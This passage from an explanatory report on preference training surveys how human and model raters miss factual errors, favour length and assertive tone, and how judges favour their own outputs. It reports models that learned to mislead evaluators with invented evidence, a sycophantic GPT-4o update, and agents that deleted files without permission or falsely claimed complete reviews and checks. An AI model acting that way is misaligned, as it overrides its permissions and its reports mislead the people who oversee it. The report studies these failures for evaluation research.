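Even a rater who had the shop's instructions and returns policy couldn't verify a promise to start the return, because only a later turn would show whether the assistant can do it.

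*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 rated conversations. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. In two others, the model said it could help with a language-learning task and then failed to.

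Raters who wrote the prompt themselves may know things that an outsider doesn't. One user in the same study, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. But people often ask about things they don't know, which makes it harder for them to spot mistakes.

The 10% in the example is roughly comparable to real behaviour. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. They inspected a citation on only 9.8% of the answers that had any, and moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address counted as inspecting it. Raters may well check more often, since these participants weren't comparing replies and hadn't been asked to verify anything.

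In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) found that raters caught errors much more often. They generated two long factual replies to each prompt, inserted errors into one, and asked three non-experts to compare each pair. The annotators called 18% of comparisons ties and picked the reply without inserted errors in 77% of the rest. If raters who spot an error always reject that reply and the others guess, they spotted an error in about 54% of the comparisons where they named a winner. Counting every tie as a miss lowers the rate to 44% of all comparisons. In the boots example, detection rates of 44% to 54% would cut A's share of the votes to between 52% and 57%.

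Giving raters the relevant information doesn't remove the problem. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people had the background material in front of them when they compared answers. They called 39 of 96 comparisons ties. In the other 57, they agreed with a language model's correctness score 41 times, or 72%.

One test suggests that language-model judges are worse at finding errors when they compare two replies than when they judge one. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) used 1,001 pairs of science answers with expert-marked errors. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines how many errors a judge finds with how often the errors it reports are real, was 0.67 for single answers and 0.53 for answers side by side. This is evidence against another objection, that comparing is easier because a disagreement between two replies shows the rater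 where to look, although that seems plausible for people. However, the two tasks may not be equally easy to guess. If half the single answers contain errors, a judge that marked all of them as wrong would also score 0.67.

### What an overall score counts

Even if raters notice most failures, their overall vote may not reflect them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested this on 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of paid annotators marked ten types of error. A different group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, by their own criteria. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

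Six of the ten error types lowered the overall score, and the other four were rare, so a single score covers more than its critics sometimes suggest. But refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's material lowered it much less.

The low weight for factual errors may partly reflect poor labels. The annotators agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), and noisy labels pull an estimated effect towards zero. People might therefore penalise an error heavily once they see it. The outcome for training is similar either way, because raters penalise a false statement only slightly on average.

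The overall score also depended on what the raters had just been asked to look for. The annotators who marked errors gave overall scores too, and their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's did. A developer can evidently make an overall vote more sensitive to a requirement by having raters check that requirement first.

### Assertive wording hides errors

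In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models the same prompts with hidden instructions to answer in different tones, such as authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. Paid annotators marked the errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Paid annotators | Researchers |
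|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The annotators judged the cautious replies least accurate and the assertive ones most accurate, while the researchers found the opposite. Assertiveness was misleading here, so this case doesn't support the best objection to the third step, which is that relying on a visible feature makes sense if it goes along with accuracy. Assertive replies also tended to get higher overall quality ratings (correlation 0.68).

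The annotators were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. Judging by the reported pay rates, though, they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of replies and had to check each reply for seven kinds of error, so few of them probably looked up much.

These figures probably overstate how much an individual annotator misses. Each reply's label was the most common answer among several annotators, so an error that only one of them noticed usually wouldn't count. The researchers' own rates come from at most about 60 replies per tone, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The difference between 2.2% and 7.1% in the annotators' marks is more reliable because it comes from several times as many replies.

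Annotators also had trouble judging one quality at a time. When the researchers swapped in a reply to a different prompt, annotators marked it as less factual, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. Their bad overall impression of the reply seems to have affected how they judged its accuracy.

### Factual errors against brevity and bad grammar

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) compared factual errors directly with visible faults. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length, the language mistakes, and the number and seriousness of factual errors, then edited the answers by hand. One answer with major errors recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress.

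The 5,280 comparisons covered every pairing of the 12 versions in both orders. Judges included 377 crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Twenty "experts", people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The table gives the ratings on a chess-style scale where every version starts at 1,000.

| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
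| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Correct, bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

The crowd rated the long answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one, which means the wrong answer should beat it about 58% of the time. The wrong answer also finished ten points above the correct answer with bad grammar, but that gap is too small to mean much. The experts rated both correct answers well above the wrong one, while the two language models penalised bad grammar more than major errors.

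The crowd's ratings imply that the correct one of the two 100-word answers without language mistakes would beat the other only 59% of the time. By the same reasoning as before, about 19% of crowd workers noticed the errors, which is between the rates in the two 2025 studies. The experts' ratings imply a win rate of 83%, so about 65% of experts noticed them.

In its explanations, GPT-4 sometimes pointed out the factual errors in a longer answer but still preferred that answer to the short, correct one.

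Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, which helped GPT-4. Its overall verdicts had put a long answer with several minor errors ahead of the short correct answer, by 1,206 points to 1,096, but its accuracy verdicts put the correct answer ahead, by 1,158 to 993. Crowd raters still scored the long answer with minor errors higher for accuracy, by 1,036 to 963. A rubric with a separate accuracy question doesn't help human raters who never look up the answer.

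The version Wu and Aji published in 2025 reports the same findings, so its evidence is no newer. GPT-4 and Claude-1 are long out of date as judges. The crowd results may be less dated, since people haven't changed much in three years, but newer models' mistakes may well be harder to spot than advice to drink ten cups of coffee.

### When the judge can see the requirement

A judge can overlook a requirement even when the prompt states it. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, built LLMBar to test this. It has 419 pairs in which one reply follows the instruction and the other doesn't. For 319 of them, the researchers tried to make the wrong reply the more attractive one. Their most common method had four steps:

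1. Take an instruction and find a similar one that asks for something different.
2. Have a weak model answer the original instruction.
3. Use a stronger writer's answer to the similar instruction as the wrong reply. It is often more polished but answers the wrong question.
4. Discard the pairs that ChatGPT usually judged correctly, then check and edit the rest by hand.

On these harder pairs, GPT-4 chose the right reply 73.1% of the time with a basic prompt. Adding general rules, such as prioritizing following the instruction, raised this to 80.8%, and the best prompt reached 82.8%. Two researchers who hadn't written the pairs agreed with each other on 57 of the 60 they judged (95%), so people who know what to look for can see the difference.

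A reward model trained on human votes chose the right reply only 38.0% of the time, well below chance, on pairs the researchers had kept because they misled ChatGPT. Any model with similar preferences would do badly on those pairs, so the score doesn't show that the reward model generally prefers replies that ignore the instruction. On 100 more ordinary pairs, it was right 70% of the time.

In Soumik's audit, Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat better on LLMBar when it reasoned first. However, LLMBar tests only requirements that appear in the prompt, so it doesn't cover cases like the shop's requirements, which don't appear there.

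### Citations that don't support the claim

Checking a citation takes more time than noticing it. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on replies from models with web search. In roughly 800 conversations, they used a language model to split each reply into claims and decide whether each cited page supported the claim, was irrelevant to it or contradicted it. They then added the number of citations of each type to the Bradley-Terry formula, as Arena does for length.

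Voters seem to have rewarded citations without much regard for what the cited pages said. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Between equally strong models, one unit of either raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Replies with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways, and "irrelevant" includes pages on a related subject that a reader might still find useful. Ding and colleagues assigned citations at random, so their experiment is better evidence of cause. Citations raised trust, but random citations raised it less than relevant ones. When participants had inspected an answer's random citations, they trusted it no more than an answer without citations.

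The best evidence against the argument comes from *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which collected 20,832 votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. The voters in the initial phase were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. The table compares the coefficients on the two sites.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
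|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Length | +0.334 | +0.141 |

The researchers who voted in SciArena rewarded citations that supported the claim and penalised those that didn't, so an overall vote can reflect a requirement that takes expertise to check. Expertise may not be the only reason for the difference, because SciArena also converted replies to plain text and gave both models the same papers, which left fewer visible differences to sway the vote.

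Even here, length had nearly as large a coefficient as unsupported citations, so one unit of extra length would offset most of the penalty for one unit of unsupported citations.

Replacing these voters with a language model would lose much of the benefit. The best judge tested, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers' choices only 65.1% of the time, while a second expert agreed with the first expert 82% of the time. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

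### When training makes a requirement worse

Training on overall votes gives a model no credit for meeting a requirement that voters don't check. This doesn't imply that training makes the model worse at meeting it, unless the requirement conflicts with the features that win votes.

| Relation to the features that win votes | Boots example | Expected effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with them | Stay under 80 words | The model meets it less often |
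| Independent of them | State the 30-day limit | Little change |
| Goes along with them | List every step of the return | The model meets it more often |

The word limit conflicts with a preference for long replies. Listing every step makes a reply longer and more structured, so a model may get better at it even if no rater checks that every step is there. Asking for the order number probably belongs in the first row for some datasets, such as HH-RLHF.

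A few careful raters can be enough for an independent requirement. Suppose two replies look equally good, but one gives the wrong limit, which lowers its log-odds of winning by 1.0 if the rater notices. If 10% of raters check, the correct reply wins 52% of votes. Training would then raise the share of correct replies from 50% to 55% with β = 0.5, or to 72% with β = 0.1. In practice, a reward model might not learn such a slight preference.

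Conflicts can also arise when nothing about the requirement suggests one. A long reply can state the return limit as correctly as a short one, but longer replies contain more claims, so they have more chances of including a false one. Suppose the model gives the right limit in 90% of its short replies and 80% of its long ones. If training raises the share of long replies from 30% to 76%, as in the earlier example, the share of replies with the right limit falls from 87% to 82%, even though no rater preferred the wrong limit.

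The main objection to the conclusion is that a model can often please the rater and meet the requirement in the same reply. A reply to the boots customer could express sympathy, use two bullet points, give the right limit and ask for the order number in 70 words. If the model already writes such replies some of the time, training can favour them over Reply B while still meeting all three requirements. The argument implies a decline only where the replies that win votes meet the requirement less often than those they displace. A developer can check this before training by scoring a sample of the model's replies with the reward model and seeing whether the high-scoring ones fail the requirement more often.

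## Models that won votes and failed requirements

To show that preference training causes a failure, researchers need to test the same model before and after training against an answer key the raters can't see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this for two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People approved more of the model's answers after it was trained, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

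### Approval and correctness before and after training

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, all experienced readers, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a competition problem. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator in either task knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

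Wen and colleagues trained the models with three different rewards:

- For one question-answering model, they used a reward model trained on preference comparisons from Chatbot Arena.
- For another, they used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind.
- For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests.

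| | Questions, Arena votes | Questions, human verdicts | Programming, two easy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Approval of wrong answers, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

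These figures also show where the extra approval came from. An evaluator makes an error by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one, so

approval + errors = 2 × wrong answers approved + correct answers

with each term a share of all answers. The share of correct answers barely changed, so the rise in wrong answers approved is about half the combined rise in approval and errors. For programming that is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 points, which is practically the whole rise in approval. With Arena votes it is about 8 of the 9.4 points. With human verdicts it is about 11 points, more than the whole rise, so evaluators must have approved fewer of the correct answers than before.

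The evaluators' effort didn't drop after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

Evaluators' comments suggest that before training, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then the other, and that afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs now often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

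### How far the experiment supports the argument

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness, meaning the right answer to a question or a program that passed every test. They evaluated these models on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Approval of wrong answers increased much less than under the other rewards. Reinforcement learning with the better reward largely avoided misleading answers, which is good evidence that those answers came from what the other rewards measured.

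On the reading questions, the model rewarded for correctness often failed to persuade people even when it was right. Its reward did not depend on its arguments, so training did not improve them, and many evaluators said they were unsure.

Each task has a weakness as a test of preference training. In question answering, the model apparently never saw the passage. The study lists the model's training input as the question and the answer options, and its base model, Llama 2, can read only 4,096 tokens at once. The reward models apparently didn't see the passage either. A model without the passage can't look up the answer, so making up persuasive claims is one of the few ways left to earn more reward. The effect should be smaller when developers give a model its sources.

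The programming model had all the information it needed, but its reward came from two easy tests instead of votes. Wen and colleagues checked that this reward resembled human judgement. It had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators and higher than its correlation of 0.49 with true correctness. The result therefore shows what happens when a model is rewarded after about as much checking as a hurried person would do.

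The time limits also matter, because someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of the passage in three minutes. People with more time might have caught more of the errors, though public voters may well spend less time than the limits allowed.

### Judges' preferences against objective tests

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gap across different models. They built SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark), which combines many existing tests of safety, world knowledge and instruction following. They found no correlation between models' results on these tests and the preferences of language-model judges. The judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy or safety.

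This lack of correlation across models is a reason not to use a judge's win rates as a measure of overall quality, but it is weaker evidence about training. It doesn't show that preference training made any of the models worse. Feuer and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which comes before preference training, had a large effect on their measures, mainly through the amount of data and the variety of prompts. The judges were also language models, and people might have chosen differently.

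There is good evidence, however, that the models voters like generally also get more answers right. *MixEval* (2024), by Ni, Xue and colleagues, is a benchmark of questions with known answers, chosen to match what people ask online. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena's vote-based ranking.

The two findings can both be true if they cover different ranges of models. A much more capable model usually writes more attractive replies and also knows more, so votes and test scores rise together. Among models of similar ability, style has more influence on the votes. If win rates and test scores have a correlation of 0.8 across all models, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.32 among models whose test scores vary only a quarter as much. The correlation also depends on the choice of tests, since safety tests often reward refusals, which Arena's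 voters tend to dislike.

Early work on preference training also found improvements. In their 2022 study of InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues gave models tasks that required answers based only on the supplied text. The preference-trained model made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, and people preferred its replies. But a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning made things up even less often. On this requirement, preference training therefore looks helpful compared with GPT-3 but harmful compared with supervised fine-tuning alone.

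In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, using labels for more than two million claims from about 170,000 comparisons. Factual accuracy has a default weight of 25%. If that weight applied directly to win rates, a model that won 51% of votes against a rival would need to win at least 47% of the factual comparisons to stay level, while one that won 60% of votes would need only 20%. The adjustment could reorder closely matched models at the top but leave a clear favourite in place despite many more errors, although Arena's composite formula may behave somewhat differently. Visitors have to switch the adjustment on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

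### Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o

Two releases in April 2025 brought the problem to public attention. Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick with a high Chatbot Arena score, but the score came from an experimental version it had not released. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena described that version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, added the released model to the leaderboard and changed its policies.

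The experimental version had entered the leaderboard in second place. The released version entered in 32nd.

This is strong evidence that a company can raise a model's rank substantially by customising it for votes. Some of the advantage probably came from tone, since the experimental version dropped in rank when Arena corrected for sentiment. But neither rank shows whether the customised model was less accurate or worse at following instructions. Meta didn't publish its full method, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from preference training rather than other adjustments.

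A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew the same month is a clearer case of a failed requirement. OpenAI released the update on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

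Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to go ahead. It later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

One of the changes was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users rate one reply instead of comparing two, but like a vote, each rating is an overall verdict. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

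A small change in weights can have that effect. Suppose the main reward subtracts 0.5 units for a flattering reply and the user ratings add 1 unit. The net reward for flattery is -0.2 units if the ratings have 20% of the weight and +0.1 if they have 40%. In the reweighting formula with β = 0.1, the first setting cuts the odds of a flattering reply to about a seventh of their original value, and the second nearly triples them.

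OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and it fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models often score agreement above correction. But the episode wasn't a controlled test, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI didn't publish results for a version without the user ratings. It does show that favourable user tests can miss a serious fault that nobody measures directly.

### Requirements that show only in later turns

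Some requirements are hard to judge from one reply because the benefit of meeting them comes later in the conversation. Suppose a customer writes "I need to change my order", which could mean the size or the delivery address. One reply gives full instructions for changing the size, and another asks which change the customer wants. A rater may prefer the instructions because they look more complete. If the customer wanted to change the address, the question would have saved time, but a rater who sees only these two replies can't know that.

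*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compared how often language models and people use grounding in conversation. Grounding is the work people do to make sure they understand each other, such as asking a clarifying question or acknowledging what the other person said. The researchers had language models write some of the turns in conversations between people, and found that the models did this work less often than the original speakers. Further training on common preference data made the models do so even less often.

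That last result is direct evidence that preference training can make models ask fewer questions. Not every missing question was necessarily a mistake, though. People may want fewer questions from a chatbot than from a teacher or counsellor, and a model that confirmed its understanding at every turn would be tiresome.

The later study *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh et al., 2025) used records of real conversations with assistants. Language models were a third as likely as people to start a clarification, and early misunderstandings predicted later breakdowns in the conversation. These findings make it more likely that the missing clarifying questions matter to users. But because the study compared models with people, it can't show which stage of training caused the difference.

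Changing when raters judge a reply seems to help. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated the next turns of a conversation before deciding which first reply was better. This let them judge a clarifying question by the answer it led to. Models trained on these labels did about 5% better at giving users the answer they had in mind than models trained on ordinary labels. The improvement is modest, but it suggests that judging replies one turn at a time is part of the problem.

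### Agents that report work they didn't do

Agents make this harder to judge because they may take hundreds of steps and then summarise them in one message. A user who reads only that message can't tell which steps the agent skipped.

In October 2026, Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models using 90,000 real agent sessions on tasks such as writing code, researching a subject or creating documents. Even the strongest models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they never performed. Arena also found that newer generations did better, so such failures aren't simply increasing as developers collect more feedback.

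The models that score highest on Arena's Alignment Index don't all lead its other rankings. Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), published about six weeks later, the highest-ranked version of Claude Opus 5.5 was second, the highest-ranked version of GPT-6.1 Sol was 13th, and Grok 4.7 was outside the top 15.

This comparison provides little evidence about votes. The Coding Index combines signals from agent sessions, such as task completion and whether users praised or complained about the work, and it covers 69 models instead of 27. Two Gemini 4 models led the vote-based text ranking in November, and neither was among the three models Arena had named. But that ranking covers chat rather than agent work. A fair test would compare votes and alignment scores for the same models on the same tasks.

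The Coding Index offers some evidence that models with higher overall scores also do better at completing tasks. Twelve of its top 15 entries were also in the top 15 for task completion, though some overlap is inevitable because task completion is part of the index. Claude Fable 5.2 led the overall index by 107 points but came second to Claude Sonnet 5.5 on task completion.

Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured false reports more directly. Twelve models had to review sets of files containing planted defects, and the test compared each final report with the record of which files the agent had opened. This comparison doesn't require judging whether the agent meant to mislead.

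Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, or about 55% of all runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything.

The rate in ordinary use may be much lower. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Tosato's figure isn't directly comparable, because it includes any undisclosed gap, not just severe cases, and Tosato chose tasks in which an agent could easily skip part of the work.

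A reviewer who relies on the final report may reward this behaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes runs on very hard tasks in which agents that cheated and overstated their work achieved less but looked better to AI reviewers. The reviewers were much more likely to miss the cheating if their instructions didn't tell them to look for it. Similarly, in Hosking and colleagues' study, human annotators who marked errors before giving an overall score became more sensitive to those errors in their scores.

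None of these agent studies shows that preference training caused the false reports, because none compares the same agent before and after that training. Human raters and automatic checks could both encourage false reports if they accept an agent's final report without verifying it. To test this, a developer could train one copy of an agent on ratings of its reports and another on ratings of its full record of actions, then compare how often each copy claims work it didn't do.

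## Checking requirements one by one

Before anyone reads a reply, a developer can list the requirements it must meet, then have each one checked separately instead of asking for one overall vote. A program can check some of them, for example by counting words. For the others, a person or a language-model judge answers yes or no to each item in a rubric.

For the boots example, the rubric has three items:

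| Requirement | Test | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the order number | A judge reads the reply | Fails | Passes |
| State the 30-day limit | A judge compares the reply with the returns policy | Fails (60 days) | Passes |
| Stay under 80 words | A program counts the words | Fails (about 200) | Passes (19) |

Reply B wins three to nothing, although in the earlier calculation 77% of raters who didn't check the requirements chose A.

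A program can't reliably check the first two items by searching for phrases. A search for "30 days" would pass the sentence "We've extended our usual 30 days to 60", and a search for "order number" would pass "You won't need your order number". A judge can interpret these sentences correctly, though it sometimes makes mistakes. For word counts, a program is more reliable than a judge.

A rubric also gives each reply its own result. If both replies stated the limit as 60 days, a rater would still pick a winner, and the shop wouldn't learn that both were wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) tried LLMBar as a test for automatic checkers but dropped it because "preference does not indicate instruction following". It introduced a set of 820 instructions and outputs instead, with a label on each showing whether the output meets the instruction's constraints.

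### Training with programs

IFEval, the most popular test of this kind, has 541 prompts with instructions that a short program can check, such as word limits and required keywords. The instructions come from only 25 templates. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had learned the templates instead of the general skill. For *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, they wrote 58 new kinds of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and called the test IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it, while some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. The new constraints were also meant to be hard, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap.

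Pyatkin and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through preference training. A program checked whether each reply met its constraints, and the reward depended on the result.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
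| MMLU (knowledge) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The IFBench result is better evidence of a general skill, because the training included IFEval's templates but none of IFBench's constraints. But the model did worse when the training used a different range of numbers from the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20. A model trained only on an 80-word limit may therefore not keep to a 40-word one.

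The AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the harm as slight. Some of the fall may reflect the preferences of AlpacaEval's judge, but some is probably a real decline in quality. Their example is a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice. Many models prioritize the recipe, while the trained models tend to prioritize the constraint. Most cooks would rather have a usable recipe.

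### Training with checklists

Programs can't check whether a reply answers the question or explains something clearly. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, trained a chat model on requirements of both kinds:

1. Four models of different sizes answer an instruction. A larger model studies the answers and lists the ways a reply could fail, as yes/no questions with an importance from 0 to 100.
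2. The chat model writes two replies to the instruction.
3. The larger model scores each reply from 0 to 100 on each question, 25 times over, and the scores are averaged. If a program can test the item exactly, its result counts for half of the item's score.
4. The item scores form a weighted average, and the reply with the higher average becomes the preferred one for DPO.

They made checklists for 130,000 instructions from real conversations and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the 72-billion-parameter version as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on pairs of responses labelled by two reward models, and on pairs labelled by the same judge without a checklist.

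| Source of the labels | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

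The first three benchmarks test whether replies meet specific requirements. The IFEval and FollowBench figures count a reply as a success only if it meets all of its requirements. The other two benchmarks use win rates corrected for style or length.

Both reward models raised the chat model's win rates but made it worse at meeting every requirement on IFEval and FollowBench. This is direct evidence that training on learned preferences can weaken a model's compliance with stated requirements. The checklist avoided that loss. It also beat the same judge without a checklist on all five benchmarks, so the benefit didn't come just from using a strong judge.

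However, the paper's title overstates the results. The checklist gained only 0.1 points on this strict IFEval measure, and the Skywork reward model did better on both general chat benchmarks. Skywork's lead may reflect real qualities the checklists missed, biases it shares with the benchmarks' judges, or both.

The quality of the checklist also mattered. When the larger model wrote checklists from the instruction without seeing any answers, the trained model scored 69.5 on IFEval, lower than before training. Applying checklists was also slow, with scoring the replies taking about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half, with little loss on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistent gains on FollowBench.

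### Adding up the items

In a weighted average, several minor successes can outweigh a serious failure. Suppose the shop gives the return limit a weight of 100 and each of four items about tone and clarity a weight of 75. A reply that gets only the limit wrong scores 300 out of 400. One that gets the limit right but fails two of the minor items scores 250, so training would favour the reply with the wrong limit.

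In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a model write each rubric from a question and a reference answer, and sort the items into four categories. Essential items are those a reply must satisfy to be valid, important items strongly affect its quality, optional items add style or depth, and pitfalls are common mistakes. For the shop, the 30-day limit would be essential and a friendly closing line would be optional. But the "essential" label affects the score only if the scoring formula enforces it, for example by giving zero to any reply that fails an essential item.

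Rubrics can also be combined with programs. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a study that based rewards on exact checks for problems with fixed answers and on rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either kind of reward alone.

### Self-preference inside a rubric

Judging each requirement separately doesn't remove the judge's biases. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the possible scores can affect the result. A judge can also still favour its own writing.

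Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured the second problem with 12 models that both wrote replies and judged them. They looked only at rubric items that a reply had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as passed. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own replies by its average error rate on unrelated models' replies, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

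The study used three benchmarks. Programs supply the correct verdicts for IFEval and LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and each item is a test that the code should pass. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by people. It has no answer key for the models' replies, so the study used a majority vote of five judges as the reference.

| Judge | Benchmark | Own failures passed | Others' failures passed | Ratio |
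|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | IFEval | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | IFEval | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | LiveCodeBench | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 | HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | HealthBench | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.7 |

On IFEval, most judges slightly favoured their own outputs, but few of the ratios were clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio is based on only 32 failed items and could be due to chance.

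The largest ratio in the study comes from LiveCodeBench, where every item has an objectively correct verdict. So a precise criterion is not enough to prevent self-preference if a model reads the code and predicts the result. Running the test would remove the problem, since a program's result doesn't depend on who wrote the code.

The ratio of 20 exaggerates GPT-5's favouritism, because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot than a weak one's. When Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with each of three strong models, using only tests that both had failed, the ratios were between 5 and 12. Even these ratios may partly reflect GPT-5 repeating its misunderstandings rather than favouring its own writing.

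For HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues also worked out how much self-preference changes a model's score out of 100:

inflation = (judge's score for the model − reference score) − the judge's average difference across all models

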